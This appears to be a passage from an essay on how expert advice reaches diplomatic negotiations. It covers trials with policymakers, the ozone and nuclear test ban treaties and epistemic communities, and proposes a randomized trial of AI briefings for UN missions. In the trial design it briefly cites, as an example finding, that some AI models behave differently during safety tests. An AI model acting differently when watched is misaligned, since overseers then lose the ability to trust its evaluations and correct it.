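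Policymakers moved towards the scientific forecasts but stayed closer to their first answers. On a scale where zero means complete agreement with the forecasts, the average gap shrank by about a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32. About 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly, while 18% did not move. A chart that showed each model's forecast as a separate dot brought policymakers closer to the forecasts than one that showed only the average and range. The choice of chart made no difference to business students in a later experiment, so organisers should test their slides on diplomats.

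Negotiators ended up further from the forecasts than the other policymakers. The difference was small, and clearer in some statistical checks than in others. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may hesitate to give answers that conflict with their country's position. If so, a delegate could understand an AI briefing and still not repeat it. But some respondents may have accepted the climate science and doubted, for political reasons, that emissions would follow the path the researchers had told them to assume.

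The interviews also show that a negotiated text can differ widely from what negotiators believe. The typical respondent gave only an 8% chance that warming would stay below 2°C under the pledges proposed at the time, yet governments agreed in Paris to hold it "well below" that level. Delegates could support the target as an aim without expecting to meet it. Researchers running a trial that measured only beliefs would have predicted a weaker text.

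### Trials about AI

The largest trial on AI, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), measured legislators' attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received expert information about AI, others received a story, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Engagement, meaning clicks through to further material or webinar sign-ups, was 28% higher with expert information than in the control group and 34% higher with stories.

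These are relative increases. If 10 in every 100 offices in the control group had engaged, a 34% rise would bring that to between 13 and 14. The difference between stories and expert information was too small to show that either works better. One of the stories, described in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Messages about ethics worked as well as messages about economic competition.

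Clicking on a link does not show that a legislator will change a law, and American legislators can introduce bills without instructions from a foreign ministry. The trial is better evidence of who will respond to an invitation. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, although Schiff and Schiff point out that those with fewer arguably need the information most. If missions behave the same way, an open invitation will attract large delegations and miss many of the small ones that depend on outside experts.

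Diplomats may also be harder to reach than legislators. In one experiment, researchers emailed UN diplomats an offer of information, randomly choosing whether it would be about other missions or world affairs. The offer about other missions drew nearly 45% more expressions of interest, but the difference was only 3.3 percentage points and could easily have been chance. These figures imply response rates of about 11% and 7%.

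In a trial closer to policy, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (*AI Education as State Capacity*, 2024) randomly assigned senior officials in Pakistan to workshops on AI. The workshops made officials more willing to adopt AI and shifted funding towards digitisation. Citizens also rated the trained officials' efforts more highly, particularly in land disputes. The researchers exposed some officials, chosen at random, to activism about fairness in AI, which reduced both their willingness to adopt AI and the funding for digitisation.

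It is unclear which group made better decisions, since more spending on AI could be wise or wasteful. The experiment shows that a course's emphasis can change what officials do, which supports the worry about who chooses the risks that diplomats hear about. But these officials had some control over budgets, whereas a delegate whose view of AI changed would still have to persuade her government.

A newer trial will test whether officials benefit from having someone to ask after a course ends. Abate et al. (2026), in *Strengthening Evidence-Informed Policymaking*, plan to split about 360 senior Ethiopian policymakers equally into three groups. One will get training in using research, another the same training plus summaries of evidence on request, and the third neither. Outcomes include requests for evidence and changes to policies and budgets. The trial runs until the end of 2027. The second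 group resembles a small mission that can call an expert during a negotiation, except that Ethiopian ministries don't need other countries' consent to change their policies.

### How ozone science became treaty limits

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, release chlorine in the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful sunlight. The United States and a few other countries soon restricted CFCs in spray cans. But in the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, governments promised only to cooperate and do research. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to restrict CFCs in spray cans too, while the European Community preferred a limit on production capacity that its own companies could easily meet.

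In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 but had not yet settled its cause. Negotiators relied more on computer models of future worldwide ozone loss than on the Antarctic hole.

One technical result entered the treaty almost unchanged. Scientists had calculated each chemical's ozone depletion potential, the damage done by one kilogram compared with one kilogram of CFC-11. The protocol lists these values and uses them to define each country's total:

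controlled total = sum of (tonnes of each chemical × its ozone depletion potential)

CFC-11 has a value of 1.0 and CFC-113 a value of 0.8, so a country that made 1,000 tonnes of each would have a total of 1,800 and would have to reduce it to 900. It could keep making all its CFC-113, which counts as 800, if it cut CFC-11 to 100 tonnes. The formula also helped politically. Japan's electronics industry cleaned components with CFC-113, and Japan could protect that use by cutting others. Governments didn't have to negotiate a separate limit for every chemical.

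They also required the parties to review the controls at least every four years in light of expert assessments. After a review, the parties can tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and the change binds every party without a new round of ratification. Governments therefore receive each assessment when they have a decision to make and a quick way to make it. The AI Panel's reports also have a fixed place in the Global Dialogue, but the Dialogue has no limits that governments could adjust in response.

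Governments tightened the controls quickly. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. DuPont, the largest producer, announced nine days later that it would stop making them. In 1990 governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries to 1996.

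DuPont's announcement is hard to explain without the science, but the company also had commercial reasons to act. American producers had accepted the idea of international limits in 1986, partly because they feared strict rules at home would put them at a disadvantage abroad. They also expected to sell the substitutes. Technical panels that included industry engineers told governments which uses of CFCs could end and how soon. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without CFC-113 or to avoid cleaning them.

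China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because of the cost, a problem that better atmospheric models could not have solved. They joined after richer countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries pay to replace ozone-depleting chemicals.

The ozone talks are probably the best example of expert advice changing a treaty. AI negotiators can copy parts of them, such as regular reviews and technical values that governments can update. The commercial conditions would be harder to reproduce. A few companies made most CFCs and could earn money from the replacements, but an AI company that holds back a more capable model has no obvious substitute to sell.

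### Seismologists before the nuclear test ban

Experts waited much longer in the nuclear test ban talks. In the summer of 1958, scientists from Western and Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva and concluded that 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships could monitor a ban. Within months, American data suggested that small underground explosions would be harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground. For a complete ban, the United States had wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

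The Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976, after Sweden proposed it. Governments appointed its members, most of them seismologists, and asked them to design an international exchange of earthquake data. Their mandate did not allow them to judge whether the system would be good enough to verify a nuclear test ban. Like the AI Panel's non-prescriptive mandate, this rule let rival governments support the work without committing to a policy.

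The group learned by building prototypes. In its first worldwide test, in 1984, countries mainly exchanged measurements their own analysts had taken from the recordings. In the second, in 1991, they sent many more of the original recordings, which other experts could check. A third test began in 1995 with a trial data centre near Washington. By then governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so the group could test parts of the system while diplomats wrote the rules for it.

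The text of the 1996 treaty closely matches the group's work. In the third test, a primary network sent data continuously and an auxiliary network supplied data on request. The treaty provides for the same arrangement, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, and lists the location of each. Negotiators added stations that detect sound waves and radioactive particles, bringing the total to 321. But they left governments, rather than the experts, to decide whether a suspicious event was a nuclear explosion.

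The seismologists' claim to have influenced the treaty is about as strong on timing, wording and access as such claims get. Prior demand is harder to assess, because governments had created the group and asked for its designs. It would be fairer to say the experts determined how monitoring would work after governments had decided they might want it.

The political change took far longer than the design work, and it did not follow from a discovery in seismology. The group had been meeting for 17 years when negotiations opened in January 1994. By then the Cold War had ended, and Russia, the United States and France had stopped testing, though France later resumed briefly. In 1995 governments extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely and promised to finish the test ban by 1996.

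However, scientists also influenced the politics. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to install American seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitors on its territory, which many people had doubted. It probably changed more minds than another paper on detecting explosions would have.

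Technical agreement still did not produce political agreement. India blocked consensus on the finished treaty in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has not entered into force because all 44 states on a fixed list must ratify it first, and several have not. The monitoring network operates anyway and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

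The prototypes are the most useful part of this history for AI. Government institutes could test the same model separately, compare their results and find out why they differ, before anyone agrees to an inspection treaty. If political conditions changed, negotiators would have a working method to write into the text. The work could be wasted, because AI changes faster than seismology did and a method designed today might not suit the systems of 2035.

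### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas offered the best-known theory of how experts influence such talks. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise who hold similar values, agree on what causes the problem, judge evidence by the same standards and want broadly the same policies. A whole profession would not usually qualify, because its members may agree on methods but disagree about what governments should do.

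According to the theory, governments facing an unfamiliar problem may not know what their interests are, so they ask experts. Members of the network give similar advice in several countries, and some take jobs in ministries or international bodies. Governments then begin to define their interests in compatible ways, which makes agreement easier. In a 1989 study of pollution in the Mediterranean, Haas found that countries where such experts had gained influence inside the government tended to adopt stronger measures. Haas later applied the theory to ozone, where atmospheric scientists and officials in several countries shared an explanation of the damage and supported similar controls.

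Critics object that governments choose experts who suit them. If a government that already wants controls appoints scientists who favour controls, their advice will match its policy even if the advice had no effect. Karen Litfin made the related argument in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that intermediaries between scientists and negotiators decided which findings to emphasise and how to present them, so political interests affected the scientific knowledge that reached the talks.

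The ozone and test ban cases give this objection some support. Governments appointed the seismologists, and in the mid-1980s governments' positions on CFCs often matched the interests of their producers. But governments could not choose whatever evidence they liked. The ozone scientists who reported in 1988 worked to standards that specialists elsewhere could check, and their findings were unwelcome to companies that had spent years disputing the danger. The objection is strongest when experts are free to disagree, because a minister can then find a respectable scientist to support almost any policy.

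That describes AI fairly well now. Bengio and LeCun gave the Security Council different diagnoses and different requests, so AI researchers as a whole do not form an epistemic community in Haas's sense. The smaller network concerned with loss of control comes closer because its members share a diagnosis and favor many of the same policies. Shared funders make it harder to tell how much of that agreement comes from the evidence.

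Historians can address the objection that governments choose their own experts by looking for cases in which experts changed the mind of a government that had not chosen them. A more direct method is an experiment that randomly selects which governments hear the experts first.

### A trial of AI briefings

A trial could begin by inviting every mission in New York to a session on frontier AI. Organisers would explain that they could not brief everyone at once and would set the order by lottery. Half of the missions that accepted would attend before a round of negotiations and half after it. Every mission would still get a briefing, which should make the lottery easier to accept. The consultations on "common understandings" linked to the 2027 Global Dialogue would be a suitable occasion.

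Before the lottery, researchers would record each mission's position from its past statements and a short private questionnaire. Diplomats do answer such questions. *What Trust Does in International Politics* (2026) draws on 170 surveys of UN diplomats based in New York. After the lottery and briefing, two readers who did not know which missions had attended would score later statements and proposed amendments. They might look for mentions of a particular finding, such as that some models behave differently during safety tests. The co-chairs would have to share governments' written proposals, because the results would otherwise leave out private amendments.

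The main difficulty is the number of missions. To compare the shares of two groups that use a finding, a standard formula gives the number needed in each:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share among missions not yet briefed, and p₂ is the share among those in the first group. The figure 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Suppose 10% of missions would use the finding without a briefing. The results depend heavily on attendance and on how persuasive the session is.

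| Assumption | Not yet briefed | First group | Missions needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending adds 15 points, and every mission attends | 10% | 25% | About 194 |
| Attending adds 15 points, but only 38% attend | 10% | 15.7% | About 1,070 |
| Attending adds 25 points, and every mission attends | 10% | 35% | About 80 |
| As above, but the second group picks up 40% of the effect | 20% | 35% | About 270 |

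The UN has 193 members, slightly fewer than the first design would need, and the trial would be unworkable if missions attended at the Brazilian rate. Organisers should therefore hold the lottery only among missions that have already agreed to come. Recruiting eighty volunteers might be realistic, but a trial of that size could detect only a very large effect. The volunteers would also be more interested in AI than other missions, so the result might not apply to those that declined.

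Researchers can learn more from eighty missions if they score each one on a scale, such as 0 to 10, instead of recording only whether it used a finding. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 126 missions. If earlier positions predicted later ones with a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for them would reduce that number to about 64. With eighty missions, the trial might therefore be feasible only if researchers record positions beforehand.

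Talk between missions would make the effect of a briefing harder to detect. A delegate in the first group might explain the finding to a colleague still waiting for the session, or draft a joint statement for both countries. The second group would then change too, and the difference between the groups would shrink. The most useful briefings might even look the least effective, because delegates might share them most widely. In the last row of the table, the session is as persuasive as in the row above, but the trial needs more than three times as many missions to detect the effect.

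Coordination between governments makes this worse. The Group of 77 often delivers one statement for 134 countries, and the European Union negotiates for 27. Researchers could assign whole groups of closely coordinated missions, but missions in a group tend to act alike, so each adds less information. With groups of eight and a correlation of 0.3 between their members' scores, the study would need about 200 missions instead of 64, again more than the UN has.

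A better design would brief all the missions at the same time, but on different subjects. Half would hear about models that behave differently in tests, and half about sharing reports of serious incidents. Each half would serve as the comparison for the other, and organisers could teach the second subject after the talks. Missions might still share what they learned, so researchers should ask delegates whom they discussed the sessions with. They could also brief most missions in some regional groups and only a few in others, then check whether unbriefed missions changed more in the groups where most had been briefed.

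A well-run trial could show that a briefing caused more missions to propose a sentence about safety tests. It could not show whether the briefing changed the final text, because every government negotiates the same one, so there would be no other text to compare it with. Researchers would still have to follow the sentence from draft to draft to find out whether it stayed in and, if not, who removed it.
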